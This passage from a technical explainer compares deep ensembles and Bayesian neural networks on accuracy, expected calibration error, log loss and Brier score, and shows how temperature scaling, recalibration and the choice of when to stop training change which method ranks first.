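Averaging lowers confidence, so it can improve calibration when the members are overconfident. Suppose each of the two members in the example gives its signal's answer a probability of 0.94 instead of 0.80, although the signals are still right only 80% of the time.

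| Members' confidence | ECE of each member | ECE of the average | Log loss of each member | Log loss of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.096 | 0.500 | 0.429 |
| 0.94 | 0.140 | 0.001 | 0.612 | 0.374 |

The overconfident members are individually worse on both scores, but their average is better on both. The average is almost perfectly calibrated, because 0.94 is the right probability when the signals agree. Its log loss is as low as that of Bayes' rule applied to both signals.

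The same is true of the temperature forecasts. If each forecaster had stated a variance of 1 instead of 2, the averaged distribution would have had a variance of 1.5, which matches its mean squared error. Gneiting and Ranjan suggest that this helps explain why linear pools work well in practice, where individual forecasts are often too narrow.

Single networks are often overconfident, so an ensemble's better ECE may come from two errors that cancel. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), deep ensembles consistently beat approximate Bayesian methods on calibration and accuracy, but their apparent advantage narrows once the individual members are calibrated. The errors cancel only if the overconfident members disagree. If both members in the example used the same signal, the average would match each of them and its ECE would stay at 0.14. *Forecast combinations*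 (2022), a review of the statistical literature, gives the same warning about overconfident experts who hold similar views.

So the best settings for a single network may not be the best for a member of an ensemble. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, tested this on image, graph, table and text data. They tuned the temperature, when to stop training and the strength of a penalty on large weights, either for each network separately or for the whole ensemble. Tuning for the whole ensemble generally performed as well or better, though the size of the effect varied a lot between tasks and scores.

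### Prior-data fitted networks

Hülskamp and colleagues compared several kinds of averaging on prior-data fitted networks, which learn from millions of synthetic tables to approximate Bayesian prediction. Given a new table with some outcomes filled in, such a network predicts the rest without further training. They used four sizes of one such network, TabICLv2, trained on tables of up to 1,024 rows, and tested them on 30 real classification data sets.

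The deep ensembles averaged the predictions of eight separately trained networks, or four at the largest size. The variational method, IVON, fits an independent Gaussian to each weight of one network, then averages the predictions of networks sampled from those Gaussians. A third method, Markov chain Monte Carlo, started from each network in the ensemble and collected more weight settings nearby. The table gives the range of relative changes in log score over the four sizes.

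| Method | Compared with | 1,000 known rows | 10,000 known rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | its average member | +1.7% to +3.1% | +1.8% to +2.8% |
| 64 variational draws | the network at the center of the Gaussian | +0.2% to +2.5% | −0.2% to −0.04% |
| Monte Carlo added to the ensemble | the ensemble alone | +0.1% to +0.4% | +0.1% to +0.4% |

The rows use different baselines, so they aren't directly comparable. By Jensen's inequality, the deep ensemble's gain in log predictive density over its average member can't be negative, but the other two rows have no such guarantee. Accuracy isn't guaranteed to improve either, though the ensembles were more accurate than their average member at every size.

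Comparing against the best member is a harder test. The researchers also trained eight full-size networks for classification and eight for regression, and evaluated them on a larger collection of data sets. They picked the best member after seeing the results, which gives it an advantage.

| Score | Average member | Best member | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score (170 classification data sets) | −0.3621 | −0.3605 | **−0.3592** |
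| Normalized RMSE (85 regression data sets) | 0.4589 | **0.4536** | 0.4548 |

The ensemble beat the best member on log score but not on RMSE. Its log score was only 0.0029 nats better than the average member's, which raises the typical probability of the right class from about 69.6% to 69.8%. But the relative gain stayed at 0.8% through all three stages of training, so more training improved the members without making their predictions agree.

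The variational results show how a Bayesian average can lose to a single network. These are the scores of the smallest network on the same 170 classification data sets:

| Prediction | Accuracy | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Network at the center of the Gaussian | 0.8073 | −0.4464 |
| One draw | 0.8035 | −0.4558 |
| Average of 8 draws | 0.8068 | −0.4493 |
| Average of 64 draws | 0.8072 | −0.4489 |

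Averaging eight draws improved the log score by 0.0065 nats over a single draw, as expected from Jensen's inequality. But a single draw scored 0.0094 nats below the central network, so the average of eight still fell short by 0.0029. That shortfall was statistically significant, but the 0.0005 difference in accuracy was not. With 64 draws, the shortfall in log score was no longer significant. For the two larger networks in this test, averaging 64 draws gave log scores slightly, but not significantly, above those of the central network.

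Hülskamp and colleagues attribute the ensembles' larger gains to their members coming from separate training runs, which end at distinct solutions. The variational draws all stay near one solution, so their predictions differ less.

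## Where do the scores disagree in published comparisons of Bayesian and other networks?

The prior-data fitted networks differed by only a few thousandths of a nat, but two methods of fine-tuning a language model on a few hundred questions can differ by more than two nats. Which method ranks best also often depends on the score. Samplawski and colleagues compared nine ways of fine-tuning Qwen3 text models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights.

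All nine methods use low-rank adaptation, which keeps the pretrained weights fixed and adds the product of two small trained matrices to selected layers. Plain fine-tuning fits one setting of these matrices. Weight decay, dropout at prediction time, temperature scaling and a deep ensemble of ten all build on it. The other four methods put a probability distribution over the small matrices:

- Laplace fits a Gaussian around the finished weights, and makes it wide in directions where the loss is flat.
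- BLoB learns a mean and a variance for every entry of one of the two matrices during training.
- ScalaBL does the same for only eight numbers per layer.
- TFB adds random noise to finished weights, as much as it can without noticeably raising the loss on the training data.

The table shows results for the smallest model on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions with four options each. The figures are averages over four random seeds, and ECE uses 15 bins.

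| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.695 | 0.209 | 1.213 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.695 | 0.056 | 0.782 |
| Deep ensemble | **0.712** | 0.175 | 1.063 |
| Laplace | 0.696 | 0.122 | 0.925 |
| BLoB | 0.702 | 0.052 | **0.741** |
| ScalaBL | 0.695 | **0.046** | 0.785 |
| TFB | 0.691 | 0.110 | 0.909 |

The ensemble has the highest accuracy, ScalaBL the lowest ECE and BLoB the lowest log loss, but only the log loss separates the three clearly. The ensemble answers five more of the 500 test questions correctly than BLoB, and ScalaBL's lead in ECE is smaller than the variation between seeds. The ensemble's log loss, however, is 0.322 nats higher than BLoB's, which is many times the variation between seeds. The ensemble typically gives the right answer a probability of 35%, compared with 48% for BLoB.

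Temperature scaling lowers plain fine-tuning's log loss from 1.213 to 0.782. It divides the logits by a fixed number, which leaves refinement loss unchanged, so the whole drop is calibration loss. The ensemble averages networks trained by plain fine-tuning, and its ECE is almost as high as theirs, which suggests that they are overconfident on the same questions.

For the four larger models, plain fine-tuning with temperature scaling came within 0.004 nats of BLoB's log loss on OpenBookQA, which suggests that most of BLoB's advantage there was in calibration.

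### Too much confidence and too little

ARC-Challenge is a harder set of science questions. On it, Laplace and the ensemble differ in a way that accuracy and ECE don't reveal.

| Model size | Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | Plain fine-tuning | 0.780 | 0.200 | 0.413 | 1.973 |
| | Deep ensemble | **0.789** | **0.147** | **0.355** | 1.423 |
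| | Laplace | 0.771 | 0.183 | 0.378 | **0.737** |
| 4 billion | Plain fine-tuning | 0.887 | 0.100 | 0.208 | 1.002 |
| | Deep ensemble | **0.891** | **0.076** | **0.184** | 0.738 |
| | Laplace | 0.855 | 0.319 | 0.355 | **0.717** |

At 1.7 billion weights, Laplace is slightly worse than the ensemble on three scores but has about half the ensemble's log loss. At 4 billion weights, Laplace has more than three times the ECE of plain fine-tuning, but its log loss is 0.285 nats lower.

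This is because Laplace is underconfident rather than overconfident. Confidence can't exceed 1, so an overconfident network's confidence in a bin can exceed its accuracy there by at most the bin's error rate. Overconfidence alone therefore can't push ECE above the overall error rate. At 4 billion weights, Laplace has an error rate of 0.145 and an ECE of 0.319, so it must be underconfident on many questions. If it were underconfident in every bin, its average confidence would be about 0.54.

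ECE treats the two faults alike, but log loss does not. A right answer with a probability of 0.54 adds 0.62 nats to the loss. Plain fine-tuning is wrong on 11.3% of the questions, so if its right answers add nothing, each wrong answer adds an average of 8.9 nats, about 14 times as much. Under the Brier score, a completely confident wrong answer adds only about seven times as much as the right answer at 0.54. That ratio is too small for Laplace to win, because right answers are so much more common than wrong ones.

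The ranking by log loss reverses as the models improve. At 14 billion weights, plain fine-tuning answers 93.5% of the questions correctly and makes too few heavily penalized mistakes to outweigh the log loss Laplace incurs from its lower confidence. Laplace is worse on every score, with a log loss of 0.851 against 0.544 for plain fine-tuning.

### When accuracy and log loss both rise

Fine-tuning can make a model more accurate but worsen its log loss. The next table compares the pretrained model, which has 8 billion weights, before and after plain fine-tuning.

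| Data set | Training examples | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Log loss before | Log loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small | 640 | 0.511 | 0.760 | 1.656 | 2.614 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 0.912 | 0.918 | 0.947 | 0.833 |
| MathVerse | 1,465 | 0.502 | 0.513 | 1.749 | 4.757 |
| SLAKE | 1,681 | 0.789 | 0.892 | 0.778 | 0.980 |
| Circuit Logic | 10,000 | 0.387 | 0.842 | 2.007 | 0.294 |
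| SymbolicRegressionQA | 10,000 | 0.673 | 0.966 | 1.918 | 0.092 |

Winogrande asks which of two names or nouns fills a blank in a sentence. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on it by 25 percentage points but worsened log loss by almost a nat. Refinement loss on a two-way question is at most ln 2, or 0.693 nats, so at least 0.963 nats of the pretrained model's loss was calibration loss. Temperature scaling lowers the fine-tuned model's log loss to 0.583 nats, so its refinement loss is at most 0.583 nats and its calibration loss before scaling was at least 2.031 nats. Fine-tuning therefore more than doubled the lower bound on calibration loss while making the model better at distinguishing the two answers.

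Repeated passes over the same training examples probably explain much of this. Training ran for 5,000 steps of four examples each, or about 31 passes through the small Winogrande set and two through a set of 10,000. Once a network answers a training question correctly, it lowers its training loss further mainly by becoming more confident. ARC-Challenge doesn't fit the pattern, because both scores improved slightly after about 18 passes.

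Samplawski and colleagues also varied the size of the Winogrande training set and kept the test questions the same. These are the results for the 8-billion-weight model with the smallest and largest sets:

| Method | Accuracy (160 examples) | ECE | Log loss | Accuracy (10,234 examples) | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.717 | 0.264 | 3.030 | **0.859** | 0.053 | 0.362 |
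| Temperature scaling | 0.717 | 0.132 | **0.636** | **0.859** | 0.058 | 0.369 |
| Laplace | 0.712 | 0.177 | 0.652 | **0.859** | **0.023** | **0.338** |
| BLoB | **0.739** | **0.126** | 0.722 | 0.850 | 0.035 | 0.356 |
| ScalaBL | 0.734 | 0.152 | 0.803 | 0.825 | **0.023** | 0.390 |

BLoB's log loss is 2.308 nats lower than plain fine-tuning's with 160 training examples, but only 0.006 nats lower with 10,234. In the benchmark overall, Bayesian methods help most when training data are scarce.

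With 160 examples, BLoB has the best accuracy and ECE in the table, but its log loss is worse than 0.693, the score from giving both answers a probability of 0.5. It answers almost three quarters of the questions correctly, but its confident mistakes outweigh this in the log loss.

With 10,234 examples, ScalaBL has less than half the ECE of plain fine-tuning but worse accuracy and log loss. Since its calibration is good, the worse log loss probably comes from a higher refinement loss, meaning that its forecasts are less informative.

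### The lowest ECE without any learning

The disagreement is most extreme for the smallest model, again with 160 Winogrande examples. BLoB has the lowest ECE of all nine methods, 0.020, but its accuracy is only 0.502 on two-way questions. Its log loss of 0.694 and Brier score of 0.501 are almost exactly what it would get by always forecasting 0.5, like the forecaster who gives the base rate every day.

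Plain fine-tuning learned something, since its accuracy was 0.555, but it was overconfident, with an ECE of 0.407 and a log loss of 3.828. Log loss also ranks BLoB's uninformative predictions above these overconfident ones, but it ranks Laplace above BLoB. Laplace had an accuracy of 0.554 and a log loss of 0.687, which is slightly better than that of a constant forecast.

BLoB's training objective penalizes weight distributions that move away from the prior. With so few examples and such a small model, this penalty may have outweighed the evidence in the data. On the 8-billion-weight model, BLoB trained on the same 160 examples had the highest accuracy of the nine methods.

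### Disagreement among Bayesian networks

A different network can win on each score even when the networks differ only in their Bayesian approximation. In *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, Toure and Stephens (2026) trained four Bayesian networks to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST. The full-rank network has a separate Gaussian for every weight. Two low-rank networks build each weight matrix from two thin random matrices, which cuts the number of parameters to about a twentieth. One uses Gaussian distributions for the entries, and the other uses Laplace distributions, which have heavier tails (and are unrelated to the Laplace method above). The rank-1 network multiplies a fixed weight matrix by random factors.

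| Network | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-rank | 98.15% | **0.0082** | 0.0795 | 0.0048 |
| Low-rank, Gaussian | 97.32% | 0.0104 | 0.0924 | 0.0059 |
| Low-rank, Laplace | 97.21% | 0.0117 | **0.0607** | **0.0043** |
| Rank-1 | **98.21%** | 0.0187 | 0.1156 | 0.0071 |

The most accurate network has the worst log loss, and the least accurate has the best. The Brier score gives the same order as log loss. (These Brier scores must be averages over the ten classes. A miss adds at least 0.5 to a score summed over classes, so summed scores would be higher than this.)

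A network's average log loss on the images it misclassifies is at most its overall log loss divided by its error rate. For the low-rank Laplace network, this limit is 2.2 nats. It made 100 more mistakes than the rank-1 network on the 10,000 test images, but the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave the right digit in its mistakes was at least 11%. For the rank-1 network, the average loss per mistake could be as high as 6.5 nats, which corresponds to a probability as low as about 1 in 640. The published scores don't include recalibrated versions of the networks, so we can't tell from them how much of the difference is calibration loss.

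The full-rank network had the lowest ECE under all four binning schemes that Toure and Stephens tried. But each network was trained only once, and the rank-1 network classified only six more images correctly than the full-rank one, so its lead in accuracy may well be chance.

The best-scoring networks changed on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. The low-rank Gaussian network had the best ECE (0.0114) and log loss (0.319), while the full-rank network had the best accuracy (89.2%) and Brier score (0.159). The rank-1 network was nearly as accurate, at 89.1%, but its log loss was 0.693. Its draws gave predictions that differed little, so averaging them could do little to lower its confidence.

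### Good ranking with poor probabilities

Toure and Stephens also compared Bayesian networks with a point-estimate network and a deep ensemble of five networks on predicting which intensive-care patients would die. They used AUROC to measure how well each model ranked patients. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than one who survived. It depends only on the order of the predictions, so adding the same amount to every prediction would leave it unchanged.

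| Network | AUROC | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Point-estimate | 0.922 | **0.284** |
| Deep ensemble | **0.929** | 0.300 |
| Full-rank Bayesian | 0.895 | 0.401 |
| Low-rank Bayesian | 0.895 | 0.433 |

About 8.4% of the patients died. Predicting that risk for every patient would give a log loss of about 0.288 and an AUROC of 0.5. All four networks rank patients well, but only the point-estimate network has a lower log loss than this constant forecast, and only slightly.

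Refinement loss can't exceed the loss of the constant forecast, so calibration loss must account for at least 0.145 nats of the low-rank network's log loss and at least 0.113 nats of the full-rank network's. The networks apparently separate higher-risk from lower-risk patients but give them the wrong probabilities. Recalibration could fix this, and comparing the networks' log losses would then be fairer.

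### Averaging Bayesian networks into an ensemble

A Bayesian deep ensemble trains several Bayesian networks separately and averages draws from all of them. Toure and Stephens built one from five low-rank networks, with 20 draws from each, to judge whether film reviews are positive.

| Prediction | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One low-rank Bayesian network | 0.805 | 0.166 | 0.523 |
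| Deep ensemble of five | **0.825** | 0.066 | 0.434 |
| Bayesian ensemble of five | 0.814 | **0.054** | **0.415** |

The Bayesian ensemble does better than the single Bayesian network on all three scores. Averaging lowers confidence, so the ensemble's better ECE implies that the single networks were mostly overconfident.

The Bayesian ensemble is better calibrated than the ordinary deep ensemble and has a lower log loss, but it is less accurate. Its figures come from one run, while those in the other two rows are averages of four, and its lead in log loss (0.019) is smaller than the deep ensemble's variation between runs (0.023). There is much stronger evidence that the extra layer of averaging improves on a single Bayesian network than that it improves on a deep ensemble.

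Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, tested how many separate runs such averaging needs. They started Markov chains from different points and added them to the average one by one. The log score levelled off after about 10 to 20 chains, both for a fully connected network on data about aircraft wings and an image network on Fashion-MNIST. A Bayesian average over only a few chains may therefore score lower than the same method would with more chains.

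### Where the scores agree

The scores all rank the same method first when it is ahead on both calibration and refinement. On ARC-Easy, a simpler set of science questions, BLoB had the best accuracy, ECE, log loss and Brier score at each of the four model sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion weights. With the 4-billion-weight model, for example, its accuracy was 0.960 against 0.954 for plain fine-tuning, its ECE was 0.009 against 0.039, and its log loss was 0.114 against 0.315.

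The scores can also agree on which method is worst. In SymbolicRegressionQA, a model has to pick which of four formulas produced a plotted curve. With 10,000 training examples and an 8-billion-weight model that accepts images, ScalaBL ranked last of the nine methods on accuracy (0.948), ECE (0.026) and log loss (0.141).

The deep ensemble did almost as badly, with an accuracy of 0.952 and a log loss of 0.132, against 0.966 and 0.092 for plain fine-tuning. By Jensen's inequality, its members' log loss must have averaged at least 0.132, so on average they were worse than the separately trained single networks. The same thing happened at both smaller model sizes. The "ensemble" row here therefore reflects a difference in training as well as the effect of averaging.

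### When the test data change

So far the test cases have come from the same source as the training data. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) found that Bayesian averaging can do well on such cases and badly on others. The researchers wanted to know how a Bayesian network performs when its posterior is approximated as closely as possible. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo that simulates a particle sliding over a surface shaped by the posterior. A single draw can take as much computation as tens of thousands of passes through the training data, so they spread the work over 512 specialized processors.

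The resulting networks performed significantly better than both networks trained in the standard way and deep ensembles. But they generalized surprisingly poorly under "domain shift", when the test inputs differed systematically from the training inputs. So approximations to the posterior that take less computation can't be the only reason Bayesian networks sometimes do badly on such inputs.

The study also shows how much a log score can depend on the sampler's settings. With the smallest of four step sizes, the image classifier had a log score of −0.331, equivalent to a typical probability of 72% for the right class. With the largest, the score was −0.895, or 41%. Longer trajectories between draws improved accuracy and the log score. ECE was generally low throughout, so it was less useful for judging the sampler.

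Comparing methods by name can also be misleading. Izmailov and colleagues found that deep ensembles came closer to the predictions of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo than standard variational inference did, although many researchers treat deep ensembles as the non-Bayesian alternative.

Later work on language models shows that methods that look equal on one dataset can rank differently on another. Samplawski and colleagues trained models on OpenBookQA and tested them on five subjects (biology, chemistry, computer science, mathematics and physics) from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. The table gives the 14-billion-weight model's log loss on OpenBookQA and its average scores over the five MMLU subjects.

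| Method | Log loss, OpenBookQA | Accuracy, MMLU | ECE, MMLU | Log loss, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.281 | 0.730 | 0.208 | 1.255 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.158 | 0.730 | **0.109** | **0.646** |
| Deep ensemble | **0.131** | 0.713 | 0.128 | 0.678 |
| BLoB | 0.159 | 0.728 | 0.171 | 0.893 |
| ScalaBL | 0.134 | **0.737** | 0.128 | 0.695 |

The ensemble was less accurate than plain fine-tuning in every subject, but its average log loss was just over half as high. Temperature scaling lowered plain fine-tuning's log loss by 0.609 nats, so at least that much was calibration loss. BLoB and temperature scaling had the same log loss on OpenBookQA. On MMLU, their accuracy was nearly the same, but BLoB's log loss was 0.247 nats higher. BLoB's higher ECE suggests that its calibration transferred less well.

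Temperature scaling doesn't always transfer either. In another test, the model has to give the output of a logic circuit, shown as either a diagram or a formula. Plain fine-tuning of the 4-billion-weight model on formulas gave a log loss of 0.773 on diagrams, and temperature scaling raised it to 0.848. The model had apparently stopped distinguishing the cases. Five methods had an accuracy of exactly 0.613 with every seed, as if they always gave the more common answer. Always assigning that answer a probability of 0.613 would have given a log loss of 0.667, which is lower than the model's log loss with or without temperature scaling.

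In the opposite direction, from diagrams to formulas, ECE picked the least useful of the nine methods:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.660 | 0.182 | 0.554 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.781 | 0.159 | 0.488 |
| BLoB | **0.803** | 0.124 | **0.470** |
| TFB | 0.626 | **0.035** | 0.640 |

TFB's accuracy was low, but its confidence was similarly low, so its ECE showed no sign of serious miscalibration. Its log loss was still the highest of the nine, which suggests a high refinement loss.

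### Noisy images and unfamiliar patients

Some researchers instead test whether a model becomes less certain when conditions change. Samplawski and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to medical scans from the SLAKE data set and asked yes-or-no questions about them. Accuracy and log loss became much worse for every method. At the highest noise level, plain fine-tuning remained confident on the questions it got wrong, while Laplace, BLoB, ScalaBL and TFB were much less certain. Temperature scaling was again competitive.

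A model should be uncertain about its wrong answers, but that alone doesn't show that its forecasts are good. A model that always gave each of two possible answers a probability of 0.5 would be as uncertain as possible when it was wrong, but just as uncertain when it was right.

A related test is whether a model can recognize unfamiliar kinds of input. Toure and Stephens gave newborns' records to their intensive-care networks, which were trained on adults. They used disagreement between draws as the sign of an unfamiliar input, and measured how often it was higher for a newborn than for an adult. The low-rank Bayesian network scored highest at 0.802, followed by the full-rank network at 0.770 and the deep ensemble at 0.738. The point-estimate network has no draws to compare, so it scored 0.5, the same as guessing. Log loss on adults ranks the four networks in exactly the reverse order.

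The two results are compatible because detection works as long as there is more disagreement on newborns than on adults, whereas a good log loss requires the right probability of death. Izmailov's group found the same contrast in their Bayesian networks, which were good at detecting unfamiliar inputs but poor at predicting under domain shift.

### Choosing which examples to label

Active learning tests whether a model's uncertainty helps choose its training data. Samplawski and colleagues began with ten labelled plots from SymbolicRegressionQA. In each round they trained the model from scratch, examined 1,000 randomly chosen unlabelled plots, and added labels for the ten that looked most informative. These were the plots with the most uncertain predictions for single networks, and the plots on which the draws disagreed most, after allowing for the uncertainty within each draw, for the Bayesian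 methods.

All the Bayesian methods except Laplace had a better log loss than the single networks. ScalaBL did especially well, and deep ensembles and TFB were also strong. BLoB, which led many of the earlier comparisons, was about as good as dropout. Samplawski and colleagues suspect that Laplace did poorly because there were too few examples to estimate the curvature it relies on well.

ScalaBL came last on all three scores when the model had 10,000 labelled plots. The researchers say it succeeds here because it can vary the weights in only a few directions, which limits overfitting when labels are scarce. With plenty of labels, the same restriction may keep it from learning as much as the other methods.

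## How much of a Bayesian network's advantage survives recalibration?

On OpenBookQA, applying temperature scaling to the plain fine-tuned model removed most of BLoB's advantage in log loss. To see what averaging over weights adds beyond better calibration, we have to compare networks after recalibration.

### How temperature scaling works

The last layer of a classifier gives each class k a number $z_k$, its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities $p_k$. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T before the softmax:

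$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

The second form uses only the original probabilities, so the method works even on a model whose logits are hidden, as Mattei and Loureiro (2026) point out in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*.

The photograph had probabilities of 0.7 for "cat", 0.2 for "dog" and 0.1 for "toad". A temperature of 2 changes them to 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, and a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. Temperature never changes the order of the classes, so the top answer and the accuracy stay the same. Log loss and ECE do change, because they depend on the probabilities themselves.

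Guo and colleagues choose T by minimizing the log loss on labelled validation cases while holding the network's weights fixed. The search is easy because the loss is a convex function of 1/T. At the best temperature, the log loss on those cases equals the average entropy of the forecasts, which is the loss we would expect if the forecast probabilities were correct.

Temperature scaling fails if the network makes no mistakes on the validation cases. More confidence then always lowers the loss, so the best temperature is zero and every forecast becomes certain. Mattei and Loureiro say the most likely cause is too small a validation set, and that one remedy is to forbid temperatures below 1.

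They trace the idea to a 1958 paper by the statistician David Cox, who used the same exponent, 1/T, to test the calibration of yes-or-no forecasts. Cox wrote that an exponent below 1 meant the probabilities "vary too much".

### Which map is allowed?

Model A of the three-model example gave its top answer a probability of 0.99 every time, or odds of 99 to 1, but was right only 75% of the time. The best temperature, T = ln 99 / ln 3 = 4.18, turns those odds into 3 to 1. Before scaling, A's forecasts implied a log loss of 0.056, but the actual log loss was 1.159. After scaling, both are 0.562.

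A's ECE is now zero, but its probabilities are still wrong. It gives "yes" a probability of 0.75 where the true chance is 0.9, and 0.25 where the true chance is 0.4. A is underconfident in the first group and overconfident in the second, but ECE puts both groups in the same bin, where the errors cancel.

Temperature scaling can't correct this, because it treats "yes" and "no" symmetrically and A's forecasts for "yes" are too low in both groups. Platt scaling, an older method for yes-or-no forecasts, also adds a constant to the logit, and that is enough here:

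| Recalibration | Log loss of A | Log loss of B | Log loss of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.159 | 0.647 | **0.540** |
| Temperature scaling | 0.562 | 0.647 | **0.530** |
| Platt scaling | **0.499** | 0.647 | **0.499** |

With temperature scaling, A overtakes B but still ranks below C, even if C is not recalibrated. With Platt scaling, A and C both output the true probabilities and tie. The ranking of A and C therefore depends on the recalibration method.

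Platt scaling also changes C's answer in the 0.4 group from "yes" to "no", which raises its accuracy from 0.65 to 0.75. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear map of the logits that never changes the top answer. A study that uses other maps may have to report accuracy again after recalibration.

More flexible maps also need more data. With 100 classes, a full linear map has 10,100 parameters, whereas temperature scaling has one. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling worked better than the full map, although later studies made the full map competitive by regularizing its parameters.

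### Log loss can get worse while accuracy improves

Guo and colleagues recorded how an ordinary network becomes overconfident. They trained a 110-layer image classifier on CIFAR-100 and cut the learning rate after 250 epochs. Test error and log loss both dropped immediately. During the rest of training, log loss rose again, but test error fell from 29% to 27%.

The extra training improved accuracy but worsened log loss. The researchers concluded that the network had overfitted in its probabilities but not in its answers. They found a similar conflict with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Strengthening the penalty kept improving calibration well after accuracy had peaked.

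A network trained for the best accuracy may have a large calibration loss, so a Bayesian network could beat it on log loss simply by making less confident predictions.

### Comparing networks at their best temperatures

Ashukha and colleagues tested how much this matters for image classifiers and found that changing the temperature could change the ranking of methods by log score, and even which method came first. They therefore proposed the calibrated log-likelihood, the log score at the best temperature, and applied it to single networks, Bayesian networks and ensembles.

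One of their examples uses test-time augmentation, in which each network in an ensemble sees a different random crop of the image. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, this made deep ensembles more accurate but worsened their log loss. At the best temperature, however, it lowered the log loss of a 50-network ensemble from 0.788 to 0.739, which shows that the cropping had improved the forecasts but worsened their calibration.

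Fitting the temperature and measuring the score on the same cases would make a model look better than it is. The CIFAR datasets have no separate validation set, and taking one from the training data would change the models. Ashukha's group instead split the test set into random halves, fitted the temperature on each half and measured the score on the other. They repeated this five times and averaged the results.

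The table shows the log loss at the best temperature for several network designs. Every method except the single network averages ten weight settings. Variational inference again uses a separate Gaussian for each weight. SWAG fits a Gaussian to the weights the network passes through late in training. Cyclical Langevin sampling is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo that repeatedly moves to new regions of weight space.

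| Method | ResNet164, CIFAR-10 | WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | VGG16, CIFAR-10 | VGG16, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.144 | 0.125 | 0.223 | 1.087 |
| Variational inference | 0.146 | 0.127 | 0.184 | 0.973 |
| SWAG | 0.128 | 0.105 | 0.171 | 0.879 |
| Cyclical Langevin sampling | 0.131 | 0.114 | 0.176 | 0.881 |
| Deep ensemble | **0.107** | **0.095** | **0.148** | **0.794** |

Variational inference has no advantage left in the first two columns. Ashukha and colleagues report that, in most cases, ordinary networks matched variational inference, dropout and a Laplace approximation once every method was set to its best temperature. Exceptions included VGG16 and some results on the harder CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, a WideResNet using variational inference with 100 draws had a log loss of 0.685, against 0.797 for the single network.

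SWAG and Langevin sampling still beat the single network in all four columns, and deep ensembles beat it by more. These leads probably come mostly from refinement, although a single temperature doesn't remove every calibration error.

Temperature scaling also raised the correlation between log score and accuracy across the methods, from above 0.86 to above 0.95. Part of the original disagreement had therefore come from differences in confidence that a single temperature parameter could correct.

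### How many networks is a Bayesian average worth?

A lead of 0.02 nats is hard to judge because its importance depends on the data set. Ashukha's group therefore converted each result into a deep ensemble equivalent, the number of separately trained networks a deep ensemble needs to reach the same calibrated log-likelihood. They interpolated between ensemble sizes, so this number can be fractional.

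Across the eight combinations of network and CIFAR data set, 100 draws from variational inference performed as well as an ensemble of 1.3 to 2.6 networks. The range was 2.0 to 6.0 for SWAG and 4.1 to 28.2 for Langevin sampling. On ImageNet, 50 variational draws performed as well as 1.2 networks, and 50 draws from the Laplace approximation performed no better than one.

This measure favors deep ensembles when training takes most of the computation. Langevin sampling and two similar methods, which collect several weight settings from one training run, typically matched deep ensembles on the CIFAR data with a half to a fifth as much training. But they needed many more weight settings, which makes each prediction slower.

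### When should training stop?

A comparison is still unfair after recalibration if the networks' training stopped at the wrong time. Researchers often keep the version of a network with the lowest validation log loss, which is the sum of calibration loss and refinement loss. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) shows that these two losses generally reach their minimums at different times during training, so the version with the lowest sum is a compromise that minimizes neither.

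Refinement loss is what remains after perfect recalibration, so they estimate it by the log loss after temperature scaling. Their method fits a temperature after every pass through the training data and keeps the version with the lowest validation loss after scaling, along with its fitted temperature. This usually selects a later version, whose loss before scaling is higher.

The experiment used two kinds of image classifier, trained ten times on each of three data sets, with 10% of the training images set aside for validation. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers. Every network in the table was temperature-scaled after training, so the differences come only from the choice of when to stop training.

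| Network and data | Log loss, stopped by log loss | Log loss, stopped by refinement | Accuracy, stopped by log loss | Accuracy, stopped by refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | **0.154** | 94.6% | **95.1%** |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | **0.983** | **73.2%** | 73.0% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.120 | **0.119** | 96.9% | **97.0%** |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | **0.120** | 95.9% | **96.3%** |
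| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | **0.771** | 78.4% | **78.5%** |
| WideResNet, SVHN | 0.109 | 0.109 | 97.3% | 97.3% |

On CIFAR-100, the stopping rule changed the log loss by about 0.03 nats but barely changed accuracy. If a researcher stops a single network at its lowest log loss and trains a Bayesian network for longer, a difference of that size could look like a benefit of Bayesian averaging.

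Berta and colleagues also tested the rule on 196 tabular datasets. It helped on most of those with at least 10,000 rows, but the results on smaller datasets were noisy. At 10,000 rows, the validation set held 1,600 cases. Bayesian methods tend to help most when data are scarce, so this noise limits what recalibration can settle about them.

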